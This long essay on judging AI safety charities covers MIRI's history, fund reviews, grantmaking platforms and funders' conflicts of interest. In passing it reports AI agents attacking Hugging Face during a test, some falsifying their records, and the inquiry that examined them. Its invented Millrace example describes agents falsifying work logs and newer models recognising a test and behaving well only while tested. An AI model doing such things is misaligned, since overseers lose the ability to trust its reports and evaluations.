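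He also worried about how the institute treated disagreement. When people rejected its arguments, its supporters often seemed to conclude that those people were less rational, instead of sharpening or re-examining the arguments. He thought it was too inclined to hire people who already shared its views and to listen mainly to them. As a test, he promised to read up to 50,000 words of official replies, and the institute sent him 13,940 words in three pieces. Before the critique appeared, Muehlhauser read a draft and said the complaints were either correct, especially about past competence, or ones the institute had never clearly answered in writing. Karnofsky counted this in the institute's favour.

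He complained that the institute had never properly explained the theft. Muehlhauser then said that two former employees had taken the money, that the institute had won court judgments in 2012 requiring them to repay it all, and that it had so far recovered several thousand dollars. Yudkowsky added that the board had expected donors to punish the institute for reporting the theft, but had reported it anyway, partly because it owed donors honesty and partly to stop the thief from moving on to another charity. The disclosure counts in favour of the institute's honesty, even though the theft reflects badly on its financial controls.

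Muehlhauser wrote that basic measures such as a donor database and a strategic plan came straight from a beginners' guide to running nonprofits. When he phoned the institute's advisers after taking charge, most said nobody there had ever asked for their advice. Yudkowsky admitted that he had never had the ability to run the organisation, and said the people he had hoped would run it hadn't succeeded either.

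Karnofsky thought donors would probably help the institute's mission more by withholding their gifts, for example by putting the money into a fund for existential risk work until something better came along. Muehlhauser thought donors should pay for the institute to improve and grow, because it was already becoming more productive. Yudkowsky said the recent improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser doubted this because many of the changes had cost very little, which seems right for the ones that came out of a beginners' guide. Yudkowsky then explained that donations had kept the institute going until it found someone able to make the changes. Both can be true, in which case donors had in effect also paid for a decade of poor management.

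Other readers had mixed reactions. *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute critique* reposted the organisational criticisms for separate discussion. One commenter said the same points had been circulating on the forum for a long time. Another, who had often read there that the institute deserved donations, found the critique very persuasive. The criticism was familiar to regulars but had not reached all of the institute's potential donors.

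### Karnofsky's reversal and MIRI's later record

After 2012, the institute handed its conference and its rationality training to others and concentrated on mathematics. In the transcript of Open Philanthropy's *conversation about MIRI strategy* (October 2013), Karnofsky asked what each person at MIRI was doing. Yudkowsky planned to write up open problems in Friendly AI, other staff were organising research workshops, and Paul Christiano was developing a result in mathematical logic from one of those workshops. This work was much closer to MIRI's stated goal than the activities Karnofsky had criticised.

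In September 2016, Karnofsky published an account of three subjects on which he had changed his mind, including the danger from AI, which he had come to see as an outstanding cause for philanthropy. He had earlier given weight to experts' lack of concern. He now believed that no established academic field had the relevant expertise, so this lack of concern was weaker evidence than he had thought. Open Philanthropy, which he then led, had already made AI risk a priority.

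Even after he changed his view of the problem, he did not admire MIRI's research. In 2016, Open Philanthropy asked technical advisers and outside academics to review several of MIRI's papers. It summed up one discussion by comparing the work to what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. It made a grant anyway, partly because MIRI had done good in ways that were hard to predict and had little to do with its research. Open Philanthropy later made more grants to MIRI.

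| Year of grant | Amount | Open Philanthropy's stated view |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 | $500,000 | Strong reservations about the research |
| 2017 | $3.75 million over three years | Still sceptical on balance, but one leading researcher had praised a MIRI paper highly |
| 2019 | $2.65 million over two years | Much the same pros and cons as before, with a committee setting the amount |
| 2020 | $7.70 million over two years, including $1.46 million from another donor | As in 2019 |

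The four grants total about $14.6 million. The paper praised in 2017 was about how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved or disproved. One excellent reviewer's opinion made it seem more likely that the research would be very valuable, but it did not show that the research would make any actual AI system safer.

Meanwhile, the research became harder to judge from outside. MIRI had begun new lines of work in 2017, and in November 2018 it announced that it would keep most of its results private by default, because it feared that some of them might help people build dangerous AI. The concern is reasonable, since safety research can make AI more capable. But the policy meant that donors had to rely on the judgement of MIRI's leaders even more than in 2012, when Karnofsky had complained about a lack of feedback.

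Open Philanthropy announced its largest grant to MIRI in the spring of 2020. That December, MIRI said that the research it had begun in 2017 had largely failed, and that its leaders no longer had enough hope in it to make it their main effort. Few charities announce that their main programme has not worked, and outsiders could not have discovered the failure themselves, so MIRI deserves credit for the admission, although it came after the grant.

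MIRI then stopped relying mainly on research to reduce the risk, and its 2024 strategy put policy first, public communication second and research third. It now wants an international agreement to halt progress towards AI more intelligent than people, because it thinks researchers are very unlikely to make such AI safe in time. Yudkowsky and MIRI's president, Nate Soares, made that case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which reached the *New York Times* bestseller list in 2025. That December, MIRI held its first fundraiser in six years, with a target of $6 million. In 2026, MIRI researcher Aaron Scher argued for action in a televised discussion of AI regulation.

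### How well the critique has aged

Karnofsky's first objection looks sound. Nobody has produced a theory that would justify switching on a vastly superhuman AI without testing it first, and MIRI itself now campaigns to stop anyone from building one. Muehlhauser had accepted in 2012 that the task might be beyond human ability, so he and Karnofsky disagreed over whether trying would help. Karnofsky's faith in experiments has proved only partly justified. Developers have learned a lot by testing AI systems, but the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a test, and some falsified their records.

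He was largely wrong about tools and agents. He was right that a system could be very capable without anyone having written an explicit goal into it, and the first popular chatbots worked much like tools, answering questions and leaving people to act. But he underestimated how quickly people would want AI to act for them, and AI companies now compete to sell agents. He had considered the argument that developers would build agents to get ahead of their rivals, and replied that this would mean ignoring conventional wisdom about safety.

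His own two-step description shows why the distinction gave so little protection. If a program can list the best action, a programmer needs to add very little for it to carry that action out. A systems administrator who commented on the critique in 2012 said he routinely wrote programs that answered a question and, once they were reliable, let them act with as little human input as possible. Yudkowsky made the same point with his examples of the car and the trading program. Yudkowsky's side had the better of this argument, although he expected designers to specify an AI's goals in mathematics, and today's developers mostly train its behaviour from examples and feedback.

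Karnofsky's third objection combined two predictions, and only one came true. He was right that the institute's early theories would probably become irrelevant. The systems that worry people today are neural networks trained on vast amounts of data, and MIRI's mathematics has had little influence on how anyone makes them safer. But he was wrong to expect that the question of whether an AI's goals are friendly would come to seem meaningless or unimportant. That question, now called alignment, is a central concern of safety researchers inside and outside the AI companies.

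The idea of "tripwires", hidden mechanisms that would shut an AI down if it behaved unexpectedly, has lasted better than the formal theories of the period. Jaan Tallinn suggested research on them while defending the institute to Karnofsky, in a conversation that GiveWell (2011) published. Tallinn admitted that nobody could yet assess their value, because nobody knew how soon AI would need them, and Karnofsky replied that this was exactly his issue. Researchers on AI control now work on something similar and can test it on real systems. The idea was good, but in 2011 a donor had no way to tell it from ideas that would lead nowhere.

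The organisational tests have a better record than the objections to the ideas, with one exception. Muehlhauser's and Yudkowsky's admissions confirmed the complaints about management, as did the theft. The complaint about feedback proved right between 2017 and 2020, when MIRI did research that nobody outside could correct. The critique doesn't deserve credit for all the later improvements, however, since Muehlhauser had started on many of them before it appeared.

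The exception is the test of endorsements. In 2012, the institute had few eminent supporters, which seemed to suggest that its case was weak. Since then, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most respected scientists in AI, have warned of the danger in similar terms. Karnofsky recognised in 2016 that experts had said little earlier because few had studied the question. Endorsements might still have been a fair test of the institute's research, since specialists could read it. The reviewers of 2016 did not rate that research highly.

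Karnofsky also gave too little credit to the institute's outreach. He enjoyed Yudkowsky's essays but did not count them as an achievement that justified a donation. The essays helped create the community from which many of today's researchers, funders and campaigners came, and this probably affected the world more than anything MIRI proved. It is uncertain whether the effect was good. Sam Altman wrote in 2023 that Yudkowsky had done more than anyone to speed up AGI, by getting people interested in it and helping the AI laboratory DeepMind find funding. Altman was not a neutral judge, and he may have been teasing. But if he was even partly right, the institute did increase the risk, as Karnofsky had warned it might, though in a way he had not described.

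### Being right about the problem

The institute took the danger from advanced AI seriously years before most scientists and funders did. That is evidence of good judgement about which problems matter, but much weaker evidence that the same people could solve the problem. By MIRI's own account, its main attempt to do so failed.

A donor who comes to think the danger is five times as likely should value a gift five times as highly if the recipient can reduce the danger, but a gift to a group whose research cannot work is still worth nothing. When Karnofsky changed his mind about the danger, he therefore had a reason to look harder for organisations that could reduce it, but not yet a reason to think MIRI was one of them. Open Philanthropy's published doubts show that it understood this, although its grants grew faster than its confidence in MIRI's research.

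Supporters of the institute could answer that in 2012 there was hardly anyone else to fund. Muehlhauser argued that it was easier to reform an existing group, with its donors and experience, than to start a better one. Karnofsky had already argued in his critique that being the only organisation working on a problem is not a good reason to support it, and that donors could set their money aside for future grants. Later events gave some support to both arguments. The institute improved, and donors who waited a few years had many more groups to choose from, some of which existed partly because the institute had drawn attention to the problem.

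A donor considering MIRI today faces a different question than in 2012, because MIRI now aims to persuade governments and the public. Neither its failed research programme nor its early insight into the danger is much evidence of whether it can do that. Its book sales show that it can reach a large audience. The next step in its theory of change is for officials to support an international halt, and a donor can ask MIRI which officials have moved closer to that position since 2024 and what part it played.

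## Judging competence when results cannot be measured

MIRI can say which officials have changed their minds, even though nobody can observe a catastrophe that doesn't happen. Donors to other AI safety organisations must also rely on this kind of intermediate evidence. Such evidence is useful only if competent organisations are more likely to produce it than incompetent ones.

Economists call evidence a costly signal when a dishonest or incompetent organisation would find it harder to produce than a sound one. As an invented example, suppose half of all organisations are competent. If 95% of the competent ones and 90% of the others have a professional website, seeing the website raises the chance that an organisation is competent from 50% to only 51%. If 40% of the competent ones and 5% of the others have made a tool that a rival uses, finding such a tool raises the chance from 50% to 89%.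 Not finding one lowers it from 50% to only 39%, because most competent organisations haven't made one either.

### Plans and promises

A theory of change helps a donor most when outsiders could see some of its steps fail. For example, the Long-Term Future Fund gave $39,000 to Robert Miles, who makes YouTube videos about AI alignment. For the videos to reduce risk, people have to watch them, and some viewers then have to become researchers or donors, or change society in some other way. Sempere (2021), in *2018-2019 Long-Term Future Fund Grantees*, found that average views per video had grown from about 20,000 to 107,000 for the nine videos Miles made in the two years after the grant. Anyone could have seen if few people had watched. Sempere thought the later steps probably mattered more, but he couldn't tell whether they had happened.

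Vague plans are much harder to test. Almost any outcome would fit a plan to "raise awareness", for example. A donor can ask what result would make the staff change their plan, and by what date they expect to know.

Balsa Research, the shipping-law group, wants Congress to repeal the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. Balsa argues that the law prevents useful trade, and it had an unusual chance to test part of this argument in March 2026, when the government waived the law for petroleum products because of the war with Iran. The argument would have looked weaker if foreign tankers had simply taken work from American ones. According to Zvi (2026), Balsa tracked the ships and found that the American fleet stayed fully employed while dozens of foreign tankers joined the trade. Balsa had an interest in this result, but it used ships' radio and satellite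 signals, so someone who disagrees can repeat the analysis.

Past promises are easier to check. A donor can find last year's fundraising appeal, in a web archive if necessary, and compare it with what the organisation did. This will become easier for groups funded through grantmaking.ai, a platform launched in 2026, because they must post public progress updates every quarter, according to Manifund's *grantmaking.ai* (2026). Donors can also check the dated outcomes in the FutureSearch forecasts at the end of 2028.

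But an organisation can keep its promises without getting closer to its goal. The Long-Term Future Fund also gave $50,000 to Vyacheslav Matyuhin for a Moscow meeting place for people interested in rationality and effective altruism. He told Sempere that the grant had kept the centre open until 2020, after which it supported itself and ran 8 to 12 online events a week. Sempere judged that the grant had been as successful as expected, but thought the case for the centre's impact was much the same as three years earlier.

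A broken promise can be a sign of competence, as when MIRI dropped research that wasn't working. The donor should then ask how long the staff took to notice the problem and what they did with the remaining money.

### The inquiry at OpenAI

If people with no stake in an organisation rely on its work, that is good evidence of its competence. The clearest recent example is the inquiry into the attack on Hugging Face, for which OpenAI gave access to Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, Redwood's chief scientist. OpenAI had a large stake in the findings, but it also had a practical reason to want competent investigators, because it drew on their work for its own report.

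The investigators planned to spend two days at OpenAI, from the evening of 29 July. Their first report raised questions about how OpenAI had put together the data, and OpenAI invited them back on 5 August. Their second report pointed out that the data were incomplete. OpenAI thought their questions were worth answering, so it invited them again on 15 August and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. The investigators also corrected themselves in public. METR says they had at first mistaken an agent's name in the agents' messages for the name of a project phase, and learned of the error on the third visit.

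The inquiry's terms limit what a donor can conclude from it. OpenAI had the right to remove non-public information, and it limited the investigators to 30 verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, although their private report had over 100. The investigators also changed some of the draft's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. The inquiry did not cover earlier incidents during training, a later break-in to OpenAI's own systems, or OpenAI's plans to prevent another attack. METR knew that its report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and says this affected some of its drafting decisions, but it stands by its conclusions.

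METR has since said that a thorough inquiry would need investigators to be able to run all the models involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar incidents, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. At OpenAI, the investigators received more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and could question staff, but training was outside their remit. One reader commenting on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning* blamed OpenAI for this rather than the investigators, and wanted companies to give outsiders the kind of access US officials have when investigating plane crashes. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, described both groups as independent but noted that OpenAI had still not disclosed everything.

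I think the inquiry is strong evidence that these three people can make sense of a complicated incident quickly. It is weaker evidence that METR or Redwood would publish something a company badly wanted to hide, because the terms didn't test that. It also provides little evidence about either group's other projects. Someone who gives to Redwood because of the inquiry should check that Greenblatt still works there and that the money will pay for similar work.

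Most claims of outside use are less well documented. An organisation may say that leading companies "use" its test when one engineer tried it once. A donor can look for the test in the companies' safety reports, or ask the supposed users what decision the test changed and what they would have used instead.

### Critics, staff and admitted mistakes

Expert review is most informative when the experts know the subject, the organisation didn't choose them, and they are free to be harsh. The reviews of MIRI's papers that Open Philanthropy commissioned in 2016 came close to meeting these conditions. Publication in a journal or at a conference is a weaker test. Larks, a pseudonymous writer who compared AI safety charities every year from 2016 to 2021, thought that ordinary peer review was very bad at keeping out weak work on AI safety, and that researchers mostly ignored such work instead of criticising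 it. Several times, Larks learned only by chance that respected people thought a well-regarded piece of work was very bad. A donor can hear some of this unpublished criticism by asking an organisation to name its best-informed critic and then talking to that person.

Staff members' track records also help. Sempere noticed that grantees who had already done the kind of work they proposed seemed to do significantly better. But experience in one kind of work doesn't show that someone will be good at another. A brilliant mathematician may be a poor campaigner, and a former official may know how to get a meeting but not which law to ask for. The people who did an organisation's best work may also have left, so it is worth comparing the names on that work with the current staff list.

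Organisations that publish their mistakes give donors something to check. Balsa's $60,000 of academic grants had been fruitless by the time of its December appeal, in which it said this was partly because it had valued peer-reviewed publications too highly. It now does more of its research itself. It also regretted not hiring someone in Washington sooner. These admissions are more useful to donors than a vague one, such as having been "too ambitious", because Balsa said how much it had spent, what it thought had gone wrong and what it had changed.

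An accusation that a charity won't admit a mistake needs checking too. ALLFED, a charity that plans how to feed people after disasters such as nuclear war, faced one about its estimate of how likely such a war is. According to *Zvi's Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF)*, the complaint was that ALLFED had averaged several estimates of the yearly risk without giving less weight to the high ones as years passed without a war, and had not corrected this when someone pointed it out. ALLFED replied that the main study it cited had already allowed for the absence of accidental launches, so a further adjustment would count the same evidence twice, and it gave the page and equation. A donor who can't follow the mathematics can still see that ALLFED answered the complaint, and can ask a statistician to check the equation.

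### Spending against output

Larks read what each organisation had produced in the past year and compared it with the budget, and admitted to having "once again failed to reduce charity selection to a science". The comparison can expose a group that spends a lot and produces little, but it depends on the reader's judgement of quality. A university centre may publish dozens of papers that have little to do with extinction, while a good lobbyist may leave almost nothing in writing.

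Cost per unit is easier to calculate but can be misleading. If Miles had received one $39,000 grant in each of the two years, his nine videos would have cost about 8 cents a view (Sempere says 7). But he also received about $12,000 a year from supporters on Patreon, and probably some advertising income, so the fund deserves only part of the credit. Sempere thought that even 30 cents a view would be cheap. That depends on what viewers did after watching, which nobody measured.

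Accounts may also leave out large costs. METR took no payment from OpenAI for the Hugging Face inquiry, but its investigators used roughly $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. Someone who looked only at METR's spending would greatly underestimate the cost of such an inquiry.

A donor can at least check that a budget adds up. Balsa's target of $650,000 is $400,000 more than it needs to carry on mostly as it is. Two analysts at about $150,000 each and a part-time legislative drafter at $80,000 account for $380,000 of the difference. A donor can also quickly check reserves. Larks divided an organisation's cash and promised grants by its next annual budget, and was generally sceptical of groups that wanted much more than 18 months' spending in the bank.

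### People who compare charities for donors

Few donors have time to do all this for several organisations, so some people have tried to do it for them. Larks's comparisons were among the most thorough, with comments on individual papers and notes on each organisation's finances. In 2021, after reading a year's research from the whole field, Larks decided to delegate the choice to the Long-Term Future Fund, because many of the groups with the best research already had enough money or were part of companies, and others didn't disclose enough for anyone to evaluate them. Larks wrote the fund's name in a simple cipher so that readers would make up their own minds first. Larks also had so many conflicts of interest, some of them confidential, that the comparison told readers to assume one for every organisation.

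The yearly comparisons then stopped. *Shallow review of live agendas in alignment and safety*, a later survey of the field, referred to "the late Larks reviews" and did not try to replace them as a guide for donors. It suggested that donors give through specialists such as Manifund or the Long-Term Future Fund.

Manifund has considered doing for AI safety what GiveWell does for global health. Someone exploring the idea for Manifund spent about 20 hours on a first attempt. There were more than 50 organisations, so the author looked only at nonprofits developing ways to make superintelligent AI safe, and found six that were actively seeking donations, most with fewer than ten staff. The author couldn't rank these six with any confidence, and concluded that Manifund lacked the resources to evaluate every organisation by hand. The attempt produced a useful list of places to look, but no recommendations.

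GiveWiki tried to avoid the problem by scoring donors instead of charities. It collected the giving records of 220 donors to 88 projects, and gave more weight to donors whose earlier choices had done well in later evaluations. A project's score showed how much support it had from the donors with the best records. In one edition, the top three were FAR.AI, the Simon Institute for Longterm Governance and the Alignment Research Center, but 22 projects had scores between 186 and 213, too close together for their ranking to mean much.

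Those scores also reflected the existing views of large funders, because only 36 people had contributed their own records and most of the remaining data came from public lists of grants. A donor who followed the ranking would often have given to groups that the big funds already supported, and GiveWiki couldn't tell which of them still needed money.

Grantmaking.ai started with a $1 million round of grants worth $5,000 to $50,000 each. Its founding announcement, *We're building grantmaking.ai*, promises a public database of projects with information about which to trust. Anyone can contribute reviews, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 441*. Three people reviewed the first-round applications: Gavin Leech, co-founder of a research company; Ryan Kidd, who runs the training programme MATS; and Marcus Abramovitch, a trader who has given away more than $1.5 million. The grants are too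 recent to show whether this approach works better than a private fund.

### What funds' records show

The best evidence of a fund's competence is what happened to its earlier grants. The Long-Term Future Fund used to explain its decisions at length. According to the fund's *April 2019* (2019), its managers combined independent votes with discussion to choose 21 grants worth $875,150. In its *August 2019* (2019), the manager most excited about a grant wrote the explanation for it, with a few exceptions, so donors mostly read the case in favour.

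Sempere checked how the grants from the November 2018 and April 2019 rounds had turned out, at least two years later. He searched for each grantee on Google and two online forums, then judged whether the project had done as well as one might have hoped. He left out five grants, worth $195,000, because of a possible conflict of interest. These are his results for the other 23:

| Outcome | Grants | Money |
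|---|---|---|
| More successful than expected | 6 | $178,500 |
| As successful as expected | 5 | $147,250 |
| Not as successful as hoped | 3 | $80,000 |
| Not successful | 3 | $110,000 |
| Very little information | 6 | $287,900 |

At least 11 of the 23 grants, or 48%, met or exceeded expectations, and these received 41% of the money. The share of grants rises to 74% if all six projects with little information also succeeded, and to 65% if we leave those six out. Sempere describes the success rate as 30 to 40%, lower than any of these figures. He found this rate disappointing at first, but thought it might be about right for a fund that takes risks in the hope of a few large successes.

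The review has several weaknesses. Sempere made the judgements alone, mostly without contacting the grantees. When he did follow up, he found that some had produced work that was unpublished or hard to find. He kept most of his individual assessments private because he didn't want to hurt people who had taken a reasonable risk, so outsiders can't check them. A project can also meet expectations without lowering the risk of extinction. Commenters pointed out that the fund had changed a lot by 2021, and the Transformative AI Fund has since replaced it. Still, Sempere was surprised that neither the fund nor its large donors had already done something similar, and a donor can ask any fund whether it has done such a review.

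The main difficulty at the Survival and Flourishing Fund is time. For each applicant, recommenders enter a curve showing how valuable they think each further dollar would be. The funder enters similar curves for how far to defer to each recommender, according to the *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*. A computer then calculates the grants. In *Thoughts on the Survival and Flourishing Fund 2024 Round*, Zvi explains that recommenders judge projects by Tallinn's charitable goals, which another donor may not share.

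The fund asks each recommender for 30 hours, which left about nine minutes for each of the roughly 200 proposals it had in 2026, up from about 120 the year before. In *SFF is very suboptimal*, a recommender named Zach says that one task was to spend an hour giving 150 to 200 applications a score from 0 to 4, or 18 to 24 seconds per application. He thinks he read none of them in full. He also found that some colleagues had entered curves for the value of extra money that didn't match their views. One had set the value to zero above $1.7 million for every applicant, and changed this after Zach objected. Even so, he guesses that the fund's grants probably do more than half as much good as a better system could with the same budget.

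Ethan, who runs the organisation behind the fund, replied that recommenders had to form an opinion on only 50 proposals and could divide up the closer reading. Zach had complained that the software deleted his changes, so Ethan searched its records and found one note that had reverted to an earlier version and three that had lost text. Donors have a reason to trust an organisation that looks for evidence against itself and publishes what it finds, though the original problem remains.

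In *Introducing Lightcone Commons*, Zvi (2026) thought Zach's specific criticisms were valid but still viewed the fund positively. He had served four times and already knew many of the applicants, but still felt "starved for time". In his 2025 guide to nonprofits, he had similarly warned donors that he relied heavily on rules of thumb. He advised them to match their research to the size of their gift and, if the gift was small for them, not to let the search for the best charity stop them from giving. By December 2026, he hadn't had time to produce a new edition, so anyone using the guide should check that the organisations in it still need money.

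### How far to trust one grantmaker

Experienced grantmakers disagree about which kinds of work are worth funding. In his 2025 round, Zvi gave low priority to training programmes because he saw plenty of good direct work and expected other recommenders to support training. Ryan Kidd, who reviews applications for grantmaking.ai, runs such a programme. In *My grantmaking strategy for surviving superintelligence*, a grantmaker who distributes a private donor's money rules out academics who haven't considered the arguments about superintelligence or who disagree with them. A well-run university project could therefore receive a large grant from one of these people and nothing from another.

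Some disagreements are about facts rather than priorities. A donor who heard only from the one expert who praised MIRI's paper would have formed a very different view of MIRI from a donor who heard from Open Philanthropy's other reviewers.

A single reviewer's opinion should move a donor's estimate only part of the way towards that reviewer's rating, by the same reasoning as Karnofsky's adjustment for unreliable estimates. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the true quality of projects and each reviewer's error both have a standard deviation of 1. If one reviewer rates a project 2 points above average, the best guess is that it is 1 point above. If four reviewers judge it independently and their mean rating is 2 points above average, the best guess rises to 1.6 points above.

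But reviewers who share friends, sources and assumptions also share errors. If half the variance of each reviewer's error is common to all of them, the same average from four reviewers justifies a best guess of only about 1.2, and a hundred reviewers would raise it only to about 1.3. A donor should therefore look for reviewers with different backgrounds and give less weight to the number who agree.

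It also matters whether reviewers see one another's opinions before forming their own. If three reviewers agree after reading the same enthusiastic comment, a donor may have little more than one independent opinion. In a discussion reposted by Granted AI, someone warned grantmaking.ai that the first few comments or famous names might sway its reviewers, and suggested collecting private opinions first. The platform had considered hiding scores but decided against it for that round.

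Lightcone Commons, another new platform, lets funders choose which evaluators to follow and read the debates between them. *Lightcone Commons* (Habryka, 2026) lists seven evaluators for the first round. Two of them, Yudkowsky and Soares, are from MIRI and wrote a book together, so their agreement would be weaker evidence than agreement between strangers. Evaluators receive a 2% fee on money given on their advice, and the platform takes another 3%. The fee pays evaluators for their time, but it also means they earn more by persuading funders to give than by persuading them to wait.

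### An invented organisation, assessed twice

Millrace is an invented nonprofit with nine staff. It has developed a test of whether AI agents falsify the records of their own work, and says two AI companies use the test. It wants $600,000 to hire three more engineers.

Ana has $500 to give and an hour to spend:

1. She spends ten minutes on the plan. Millrace expects companies to run the test before they release a model and to fix what it reveals. This could fail visibly, because a company might refuse to run the test or might ignore a bad result.
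2. She spends fifteen minutes on last year's appeal. Millrace promised a public version of the test by June and a second test by December. The public version came out in September. The second test never appeared, and the annual report explains that it accused too many honest agents.
3. She spends fifteen minutes looking for outside use. One company's safety report includes results from the test. She finds nothing from the other company.
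4. She spends ten minutes on money. Millrace's Form 990 shows that it spent $1.6 million last year and has $2 million in reserve, enough for 15 months. The request comes to $200,000 per engineer, which is plausible once she includes taxes and computing costs.
5. She spends ten minutes on critics. A researcher has written that newer AI models can recognise the test and behave well while they are taking it. Millrace hasn't replied.

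Ana can now be fairly sure that Millrace is a functioning organisation that does roughly what it promises. She can't tell whether the critic is right, and that could decide whether the test is worth anything. She also doesn't know whether a large funder would pay for the engineers anyway.

Ben has $50,000 to give and a week to decide. Habryka suggests that funders who want to choose organisations themselves spend about 50 hours on it, although that includes comparing many applicants. Ben starts with the question Ana couldn't answer, because nothing else matters much if the test doesn't work.

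He asks Millrace to put him in touch with the second company. An engineer there says they stopped using the test after two months because their new model recognised it. Ben then pays an independent researcher to try the public version, with deliberately falsified records mixed in. The test catches 80% of the falsified records with an older model but only 45% with a newer one. When he tells Millrace, the staff admit that they have known since August and haven't told donors, and they show him a costed plan to fix the problem.

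Next, he calls two funders that gave Millrace nothing. One never had time to read the application, and the other thought AI companies should pay for such tests themselves. Neither doubted the team, so their refusals are weak evidence against Millrace. A former employee confirms that the staff are skilled but slow to publish bad news. Millrace says it will hire two engineers even if Ben gives nothing, so his gift would help pay for the third.

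Ben offers $20,000 now for work on the test. He will give the other $30,000 if, by June, Millrace has published the weakness and the same researcher finds that a new version of the test catches at least 70% of falsified records with the newer model. He writes down a 60% chance that this will happen, so that he can check his judgement later. If Millrace had denied the problem after seeing the results, Ben would have given the money to a fund.

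Ana's hour was enough to reject a bad organisation, but not to choose confidently between good ones. She would probably do better to delegate. Suppose a 50-hour week of research makes a gift do 20% more good. For Ben, that is like giving an extra $10,000, or $200 per hour of research. For Ana, it is like giving an extra $100, or $2 per hour, and she could do more good by working a few extra hours and donating her pay.

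She would do better to spend her hour choosing a fund. She could read its recent grants, check that she shares its managers' priorities and see whether they report failures. The Transformative AI Fund takes gifts from anyone, as does a pooled fund run by Longview, which received $1.5 million from 2,171 donors in 2025. Lightcone Commons is meant for people who give at least $100,000 a year, so it is closed to her and probably to Ben.

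However, Zvi thinks the best places to give are those where the donor has local knowledge. If Ana had worked with Millrace's founder for three years, she might know more about the founder's honesty than any grantmaker could learn in a few minutes. If she also knew that the large funders had never heard of Millrace, she would have less reason to worry that they had rejected it, and giving directly would make sense even with only $500.

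Ben should delegate too if the decision depends on technical work that he can't judge and can't pay someone to check, or if a project needs an answer before he can finish investigating. If he does investigate, he should send what he learns to the funder that never had time to read Millrace's application, because that funder could make a much larger grant.

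## Conflicts of interest: who pays the people who warn

Ben would have learned a lot about Millrace's engineers from his week of research, but little about whether they feel free to criticise the companies that use their test. Honest and competent people can still soften a finding or avoid a subject because of who pays them, sometimes without noticing.

This can happen in three ways:

- An organisation that gets most of its money from one donor may avoid anything that would upset that donor.
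- An organisation that takes money from AI companies, or needs access to their models, has a reason to stay on good terms with them.
- An organisation that raises more money when people are frightened has a reason to frighten them.

Company money favours reassurance, while income from alarm favours exaggeration, so two groups with conflicts of interest can err in opposite directions.

### Dependence on one large funder

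Epoch AI's *Funders* lists donations of $70,000 or more to Epoch, a nonprofit that publishes data on AI progress. Coefficient Giving has donated $47.8 million since 2022, including $22.7 million in October 2026. The other donations with a stated amount add up to about $2.2 million, so Coefficient gave about 96% of the stated total. Its share of Epoch's whole income is lower, because Epoch also receives smaller gifts and earns an undisclosed amount from contracts.

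A funder can influence an organisation that depends on it without making threats. If one foundation's decision could close the organisation, staff have a reason to choose projects that the foundation's grantmakers like and to soften their criticism of its other grantees. Finding a replacement is also hard when one funder supplies so much of the field's money.

Redwood Research had a large grant from Coefficient when its chief scientist helped examine OpenAI's agents after the attack on Hugging Face. Stan puts the grant at $36 million, while Coefficient says its grantmakers have recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years. The grant gave OpenAI no hold over Redwood, and probably made it easier for Redwood to say things OpenAI disliked. But much of Coefficient's money comes from Moskovitz, who invested in OpenAI's rival Anthropic, so a critic could suspect Redwood of being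 too hard on OpenAI. That connection is a good reason to disclose the grant, though it isn't evidence that anyone slanted the findings.

### Coefficient Giving's ties to Anthropic

Coefficient has several personal ties to Anthropic. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic co-founder Daniela Amodei, her brother Dario used to advise Coefficient, and Carlsmith moved from Coefficient to Anthropic. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic too, according to *Anthropic entrusts its AI oversight to globalist cronies* (2026), an article in the conservative outlet The Blaze.

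Moskovitz and Tuna also have a financial tie to Anthropic, a stake that Forbes India valued at $500 million. Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, claimed in a post on X that the shares had since grown to more than $7.7 billion and made up most of Good Ventures' portfolio. His figure is unverified, but an early stake in a company now worth about $1.5 trillion has probably grown a great deal.

A nonprofit vehicle now holds the stake, so the couple have much less personal motive to favour Anthropic, but their philanthropy will still have more to give away if Anthropic does well.

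The funder also has a conflict-of-interest policy for all its staff. In its public summary of the policy, Open Philanthropy acknowledged that many staff had close personal ties to organisations that benefited from its grants. It said these ties gave staff useful information but could create conflicts, which the policy aimed to handle openly and fairly. A donor can't tell from the summary how well staff follow the policy on a particular grant, and rules about employees' relationships can't remove a conflict that comes from the investments of the funder's own donors.

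Bass goes much further, saying that METR, which tests Anthropic's models, is on Anthropic's "payroll". METR says it has never accepted funding from AI companies. Neither Coefficient nor Good Ventures appears on its incomplete list of supporters, but the list does include grants recommended by the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Much of that fund's money comes from Jaan Tallinn, who led Anthropic's 2021 funding round, according to the newsletter *Who Funds the Watchdogs*. So METR has probably received some money from an early investor in Anthropic, which is a real conflict but a much weaker one than being paid by the company.

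Tallinn is also the main funder of SaferAI, a group that rates AI companies. The newsletter concedes that three downgrades by SaferAI suggest its ratings aren't simply friendly. But it criticises SaferAI for publishing no policy on conflicts of interest, which would be a fair criticism even if every rating were right.

### The FrontierMath disclosure

Epoch announced FrontierMath, a test of difficult unpublished mathematics problems, in November 2024. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had scored 25.2%, when the previous best was 2%, and it used the result in its marketing, according to The Decoder. Epoch first publicly mentioned OpenAI's role that same day, when it thanked OpenAI for its support in a new version of its paper.

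More than 60 mathematicians had helped write the FrontierMath problems. A post on the LessWrong forum, *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, complained that many of them had not known who was paying. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, replied, "We made a mistake", and said Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell them. By 21 January 2025, the business press had reported the story.

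In Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, Epoch then set out the terms:

- OpenAI had commissioned 300 problems and owned them. It could see the problems and their solutions, except for the solutions to 50 problems that Epoch was still setting aside.
- Epoch could test any company's models and publish the results, but needed OpenAI's written permission to share the problems with anyone else.
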